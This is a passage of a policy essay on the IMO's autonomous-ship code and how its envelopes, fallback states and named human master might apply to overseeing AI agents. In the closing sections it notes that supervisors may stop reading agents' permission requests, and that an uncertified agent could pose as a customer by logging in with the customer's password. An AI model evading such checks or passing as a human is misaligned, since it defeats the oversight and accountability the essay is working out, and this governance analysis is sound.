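The State's point was reasonable because, after a collision, the victim may be unable to tell whether a sensor, a software supplier, an operator or a satellite link was to blame, and the owner's side holds most of the evidence. The code requires records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened, but it gives access to the flag State and accident investigators, not to victims. However, strict liability could make the owner of an autonomous ship pay for a collision that a crewed ship caused, unless the rule made an exception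 for the other ship's fault.

After a collision on the high seas, article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag State or the master's own state to prosecute the master. Read literally, this would stop Singapore from prosecuting a Filipino master who caused such a collision while commanding a Norwegian ship from a desk in Singapore. IMO notes that some delegations in the joint group were already concerned about how a flag State would oversee a centre in another country. The Legal Committee answered that the two states would need to make suitable arrangements, and the joint group saw no need to take the matter further.

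### Helping people in distress

The duty to rescue people at sea is a good test of the code's answer because the law places it on the master and much of the work is physical. Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges states to require masters to help anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea, and to go as fast as possible to rescue people in distress when told they need help. The article would therefore have nobody to apply to if a ship had no human master. Masters need not put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger, and have to go to a rescue only so far as can reasonably be expected of them.

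The MSC decided in 2025 that ships without crews should be able to help people in distress, according to Marine Link. Chapter 21 of IMO's code therefore requires each ship to have a plan that enables the master to help. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely with no crew present. Survivors should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote centre.

A master ashore can have a ship with nobody on board change course, relay radio messages, shelter a lifeboat from the wind and lower a ladder. The ship cannot easily lift an unconscious person out of the water. The master still has to judge how much one can reasonably expect of such a ship.

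The rescue then creates a problem, because once survivors climb aboard there are people on the ship, and under paragraph 14.2.1.12 the master should be there with them. Chapter 21 is plainly written for a master who is not on board, since it provides a link between the survivors and the centre. It would help to have an exception like the one in SOLAS, which excludes shipwrecked people whom the master was obliged to take on board when determining which of its provisions apply to a ship. The code's rule on the master has no such exception. Everybody would presumably read one into it, but the binding version ought to include it.

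### A named human for AI agents

The IMO's rule, applied to AI agents, would make a named human responsible for an agent at all times and give that person the means to intervene. A legislature could enact the first requirement in one sentence, but the second is much harder to meet, because agents can act faster than ships and one company can run thousands of them.

When two ships approach each other in open water, their masters usually have some minutes to think. An agent that makes payments could send a hundred of them while its supervisor reads the first. A stop button would then prevent further payments but would not recover the money already sent. IMO's code requires that operators have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over. To meet that standard with a fast agent, a company would have to require a person's approval before any irreversible action, much as the master approves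 a voyage plan, and let the agent proceed freely with the rest. Waiting for approval gives up some of the speed that made the agent worth using.

The number of agents is a bigger obstacle. If a thousand agents each need one thirty-second decision an hour, their supervisor has more than eight hours of work every hour. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, leaving the supervisor with many failures to handle at once. No one person can be master of a thousand agents in the sense the code intends. Someone can still be responsible for the limits on what the agents may do, the tests they passed and the decision to keep them running, but that is closer to a shipping company's job than a master's.

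Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a reason to distrust the whole idea of naming a responsible human. Elish argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for an accident, even when that person had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots received much of the blame, although years of reliance on automation had given them little practice at flying by hand. A master ashore who relies on other people's cameras to supervise other people's software could easily be blamed in the same way.

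A person who will have to answer for an accident has a strong reason to prevent one. They will ask for better alarms, object to supervising a second ship at the same time, and stop a voyage that looks unsafe. If nobody is named as master, everyone involved can assume someone else is watching.

Which of these arguments is right depends mostly on whether the named person can refuse. A shipmaster can, at least on paper, because the company must preserve the master's overriding authority. An employee listed as the human supervisor of a customer-service agent usually has no power to take it offline, so naming that employee would produce the scapegoat Elish describes. It also matters who pays. A company that uses agents should remain liable after appointing a supervisor, as a shipowner does after appointing a master.

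There is still little evidence on how people supervise agents in practice, and some of the best comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is roughly what a ship's master does. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That could mean most requests were harmless, or that people had stopped reading them.

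Neither study measured how many harmful actions the users caught. A regulator could measure this by having companies plant faulty actions among an agent's requests and count how many the supervisor stops. It could then let companies give a supervisor a second agent only if that person did well.

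## Writing the code and trying it before it binds

The rule that every ship must have one human master takes up a few paragraphs of the 24-chapter code. Most of the rest covers how a company gets a ship approved, what the ship may then do, and what happens when something fails. The code is voluntary for now because few states had experience with autonomous ships.

### How the code fits around the treaties

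The MASS Code leaves SOLAS and the other treaties in force. Under IMO's text, it applies only where the flag State considers compliance with another instrument "impracticable or insufficient". The ship's record therefore includes a gap analysis of its departures from the ordinary rules. In effect, every owner repeats the IMO's audit for a single ship, which should be easier because the reviewers can examine an actual design. But two flag States may disagree about what is impracticable, and an owner can register with the more lenient one.

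The code covers cargo ships, but not high-speed cargo craft or warships. Keeping passengers out of a trial is sensible, though it excludes ships like the Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*. The MSC invited states to apply the code, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. *Reach Remote 1*, which already sails with no one aboard, is almost certainly that small.

IMO describes parts I and II of the code as prescriptive and part III as goal-based. The goal of part III's fire chapter, for example, is that fire-safety systems are effective. One functional requirement under that goal is a means to detect, confirm and locate a fire. The "expected performances" under that requirement include keeping detection and confirmation independent of each other. A designer could detect a fire with a heat sensor and confirm it with a camera, or use technology that hasn't been invented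 yet. The label "prescriptive" fits part II less well, because although its chapter on certificates gives definite instructions, its chapter on system design mostly lists qualities a system should have, such as robustness.

The code sets the safety standard for an autonomous ship at the level "expected of a conventional ship" and gives no figure. The drafters therefore didn't have to agree on a number, but the flag State is left with a difficult comparison. A ship with nobody aboard puts no crew at risk of drowning, but it also has nobody to put out a small fire before it spreads. The code doesn't explain whether a lower risk of one kind can make up for a higher risk of the other.

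The owner describes a mode of operation for each function instead of using the audit's four degrees of autonomy. For each mode, the owner specifies whether a human or software performs the function, who or what supervises it, and where each of them is. The mode can change during a voyage. For example, software might avoid collisions in open water while an operator on land supervises it, and the operator might then steer the ship into port. Other software might run the engines throughout the voyage.

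### Getting one ship approved

A hypothetical Swedish container ship would cross the North Sea between Gothenburg and Immingham with nobody aboard, and operators would control it from a centre in Gothenburg. IMO's code sets out five approval steps, which can overlap.

The company first develops a preliminary design and a concept of operations. The flag State bases every later assessment on the concept of operations, which describes the ship, its systems, the centre, and the division of work between people and software. It also defines the operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship as a whole can operate safely. For this ship, the envelope might include a fixed route, waves of up to four metres and at least one working satellite link. IMO's model document also suggests limiting traffic, for example to no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, where the company chooses X.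 Each system has its own limits, called its operational design domain. A camera, for instance, might need two miles of visibility.

A risk assessment then examines how all this could go wrong, including through single events that disable several systems at once. If one failure would cut off power to both the radar and the satellite links, the design needs another layer of protection with a separate power supply.

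In the second step, the flag State gives preliminary approval to the design and approves a plan for testing it. The third step is testing, and once the individual systems have passed their tests and any simulations, the flag State can issue provisional certificates. These let the ship start work in a set area for a set period while full-scale tests continue. Under the code, the ship should have extra protection at this stage. The company might put a crew aboard, in which case the master would have to be aboard too. At MSC 111 it was still not entirely clear whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue provisional certificates. Under the adopted text the flag State issues them, but Britain would presumably still want a say over trials off Immingham.

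The fourth step is final approval, which brings the full certificates. The fifth is operation, with regular surveys and a reassessment of the relevant risks whenever the concept of operations changes.

The ship and the centre have separate certificates because either can change without the other. The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. If its certificate for the Swedish ship lapses, the flag State should review the ship's own certificate and any other certificates it has issued to the centre. A serious fault at one centre could therefore stop several ships.

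### Losing the link

One of the ship's two satellite links fails halfway across the North Sea. Under the code, the connection should survive a single failure, so the second link takes over and carries the most important data first. The communication system is now outside its limits, but the ship as a whole is still inside its envelope. The code's term for this is a degraded state, and the voyage can continue.

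When the second link then fails, nobody on land can steer the ship, so it leaves its envelope and must enter a fallback state. It might slow down and hold its position away from the shipping lane, or drop anchor if the water is shallow enough. It still has to keep clear of other ships. A ship approved for remote operation therefore needs software that can navigate unaided for a while, or some other way to stay safe without its operators.

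If the engine also fails and the ship drifts towards a wind farm, no planned fallback state will help. The company then activates a contingency plan, which might mean sending a tug and asking the coastguard to warn other vessels.

The code is weakest when both links are down. The ship should be able to tell its operators that it has entered a fallback state, and the master should be able to intervene, but both require a connection. The centre has to notice that contact has been lost and trust that the ship is following the plan. IMO's record of MSC 111 includes the view that the rules do not yet deal adequately with connectivity and that networks need oversight similar to that of the maritime distress system.

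Much also depends on how the company defines the envelope. If it can show that the ship is safe for six hours without any link, losing both links might count only as a degraded state. The flag State's review of the envelope therefore matters more than the code's definitions.

### What an inspector can test

Chapter 10 of the code lists eight software principles. An inspector can test compliance with some of them, especially when they are read with requirements elsewhere in the code.

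| Principle | What an inspector could do | Can the ship fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, including override | Take control during a sea trial and time it | Yes |
| Proportionality (use within defined limits) | Push a system past a limit in simulation and see whether it notices | Yes |
| Accountability | Ask the company to reconstruct a past decision from its logs | Yes, if the logs are incomplete |
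| Robustness | Run many different scenarios | Only if the flag State sets a pass mark |
| Explainability | Ask operators why the system acted as it did | Only in clear cases |
| No unintended bias | Very little | No, until someone defines bias |

Override is the easiest to test because the navigation chapter is specific. The control has to be simple, work independently of the system it overrides, and take effect immediately. Explainability is harder to test because the code calls for it in "all decision-making processes". A neural network can steer well even if no engineer can trace why it made a particular turn, and chapter 10 doesn't distinguish trained models from hand-written software. An inspector could check that operators understand the system's limits and typical errors, which is useful but much less than the principle calls for.

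The provision on bias is a single sentence stating that developers should prevent it. On a ship, bias could mean that a camera system trained mostly on pictures of large merchant ships overlooks wooden fishing boats. A rule that the system must detect both equally well at a given distance would be testable. The experience-building phase could produce such rules.

A test result may no longer be valid after a software update. IMO's code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates that could affect the software's compatibility, security or stability. But an update might make the ship turn later to avoid a collision without affecting any of these. The list is not exhaustive, and the company should re-evaluate its concept of operations after any software change, so a careful flag State could still demand a survey. IACS's *Comments of substance on document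 MSC 111/5/6* (2026) proposed recording the certified software version for both ship and centre, and using the version number to show when a new survey is due. An inspector in port could then compare two numbers, though somebody would still have to decide which updates require a new number.

### A timetable that slipped

The 2019 interim guidelines gave states a common basis for trials, but permanent rules took longer than the IMO expected. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 105), 20-29 April 2022* (2022) described a plan to adopt the voluntary code in the second half of 2024. Nautilus International, a seafarers' union, reported that the voluntary code would take effect in 2025 and that a binding code would follow in 2028.

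The MSC adopted the voluntary code about a year and a half late, and the binding code is now four years behind the original plan. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the current deadlines as adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. SOLAS amendments normally enter into force at four-year intervals, so missing a deadline by a few months can delay entry into force by four years. This is probably why several delegations at MSC 111, which considered 2032 unrealistic, proposed 2036 rather than 2033.

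The working group admitted that the date was ambitious but kept it. IMO's road map includes a later check on whether the binding code is mature enough, and the date may move after that. The shipping news site gCaptain calls the timetable compressed for an industry used to rules changing over decades. Even so, the timetable leaves five and a half years between the voluntary code and the binding one, compared with about three in the original plan.

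### The experience-building phase

The IMO plans to use most of that time to learn how the code works in practice. The road map has three overlapping workstreams: collecting data, analysing it, and drafting the binding code and a new chapter XVI of SOLAS. The IMO has scheduled four summaries of the data and one comprehensive report, and nine of its bodies will review the voluntary code. Drafting begins in 2028, so the drafters will start with less than two years of data.

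Several states and organisations sent designs for the phase to MSC 111. According to IMO, South Korea proposed three stages modelled on the phase for the ballast water convention, which aims to stop ships from carrying species between seas. Norway and its co-sponsors also drew on earlier IMO instruments. Japan wanted the committee to define the phase's purpose first, and proposed a standard form with three categories of feedback. One Sea, an association of companies working on autonomous shipping, asked for standardised data, strict deadlines and a search for barriers to the technology.

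These designs overlap a good deal, but Japan was right to begin with the purpose of the phase. Companies would report costs and delays if the purpose were to find out what slows the technology down, but finding out what is dangerous would require reports of near misses and failed handovers, which companies have less reason to volunteer.

MSC 111 did not choose between them. It told its working group to finish the code and the certificates first and to discuss the framework for the phase "if time permits", and the group did not have time. The committee invited new proposals for its next session and gave the working group draft instructions to produce a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a database. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) lists the dates of that session, so in early December the code has been in effect for five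 months without an agreed way to report on it.

The ballast water convention became binding in 2017, near the start of its experience-building phase, so the data came from ships that had to comply. Data on the MASS Code will instead come from companies that chose to take part. Mehrangiz Shahbakhsh warns in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, published by the industry association Shipping Australia, that narrow, promotional trials could create false confidence. Shahbakhsh wants reports to include near misses, unsafe states and failed transfers of control, along with the cause of each and whether the ship was in open water or near a port.

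The accident record of a few ships is too small to show that they are as safe as conventional ones. If ten ships sail for three years and none sinks, that makes 30 ship-years without a loss. A common statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of ship-years to get the highest loss rate compatible with such a record at 95% confidence. Here that is one ship in ten sinking each year, which would be appalling for a cargo fleet. A trial of this size can still measure how often operators had to step in and how often the fallback state worked.

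Delegations at MSC 111 also raised concerns that many developing countries have limited technical expertise and institutions for overseeing autonomous ships, and suggested that the phase take account of this. This is a practical problem even for countries that never register an autonomous ship, because one may still arrive in their ports. The Cook Islands asked how the IMO would secure a fair transition for the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, who may need other work. None of the three workstreams deals with that question directly.

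Industry is understandably impatient, because a shipowner who orders a vessel now cannot know what the binding code will require. But one view at MSC 111 was that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. That seems right, since states can keep approving ships under the voluntary code while they wait.

### Envelopes and fallback states for AI agents

Companies could borrow much of the code's design for AI agents without waiting for a treaty. An agent that handles refunds could have an envelope that specifies the shops it serves, the largest refund it may pay and the hours when a supervisor is available. A provisional certificate could let it serve a few hundred customers before expanding to a million.

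An agent may have trouble recognising the edge of its envelope. A ship can measure wave height, but no instrument measures whether a customer's request is still routine. It is safer to enforce limits outside the agent, for instance through a bank account that rejects any refund above £200.

Designers also need to think about fallback states, because stopping is not always safe. If an AI travel agent cancels a customer's old flight and then loses contact with its supervisor, stopping leaves the customer with no flight. The designer could require the agent to book the new flight before cancelling the old one, or let it finish a transaction it has already begun.

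For AI agents, the rough equivalent of a "conventional ship" is a competent employee doing the same work. A company can compare an agent's error rate on refunds with an employee's. It has no such baseline when an agent does something no employee ever did, such as negotiating with ten thousand suppliers in an afternoon.

The IMO's survey cycle would not suit agents. A developer can change the underlying model every few weeks, and the company using it can change the agent's instructions and tools in between. A version number like the one IACS proposed would need to cover all three. Automatic tests could check each new version, and human inspectors could look only at large changes. The rules would also have to change faster. Ships last for decades, so data from 2027 will still be relevant to many ships in 2032, but few of today's agents will still be in use by then.

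### An IMO for AI

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international AI organisation that draws partly on the IMO. The organisation would certify states, not companies or AI systems, for how well they oversee AI under common standards. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and restrict exports of specialised chips to those states.

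This addresses a known weakness of the maritime system, which is that owners can register their ships in a lenient state. The IMO already audits its member states, and at MSC 111 it noted lessons from 11 mandatory audits completed between 2022 and 2024. But a bad audit does not by itself shut a state's ships out of foreign ports. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a state that failed its audit could lose access to markets, which would give it a much stronger reason to improve.

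A ban on imports would be hard to enforce because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified AI system helped to design a pump, whereas a port inspector can see a ship. Certification also requires states to agree on standards, and the IMO took nine years to produce a voluntary code for machines that most of its members understood fairly well. A ban would work best against states that depend on trade with participating states, and worst against a large economy that leads in AI and refuses to join.

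The two kinds of technology also give a regulator different things to hold on to.

| | Ship | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One hull with one IMO number | Many copies can run at once |
| Responsible state | The flag State | Developer, operator, server and user may be in four countries |
| Change of jurisdiction | Ends the MASS certificate | May take minutes and leave no public record |
| Place of inspection | The next port | No fixed place |
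| Enforcement | The port State detains the ship | A host can shut down only the copies it runs |

The last row depends on how the developer distributes the model. The developer's home state can order a shutdown that stops every copy of an agent if the agent runs only on the developer's servers, but not if anyone can download the model.

Agents still need other people's services to do anything important, and those services could check agents the way ports check ships. A bank could refuse to let an agent move money unless the agent presents a valid certificate and a named company accepts liability for it. The bank would first need to know that it is dealing with an agent, which is harder than recognizing a ship, because an uncertified agent could log in with a customer's password and look like the customer.
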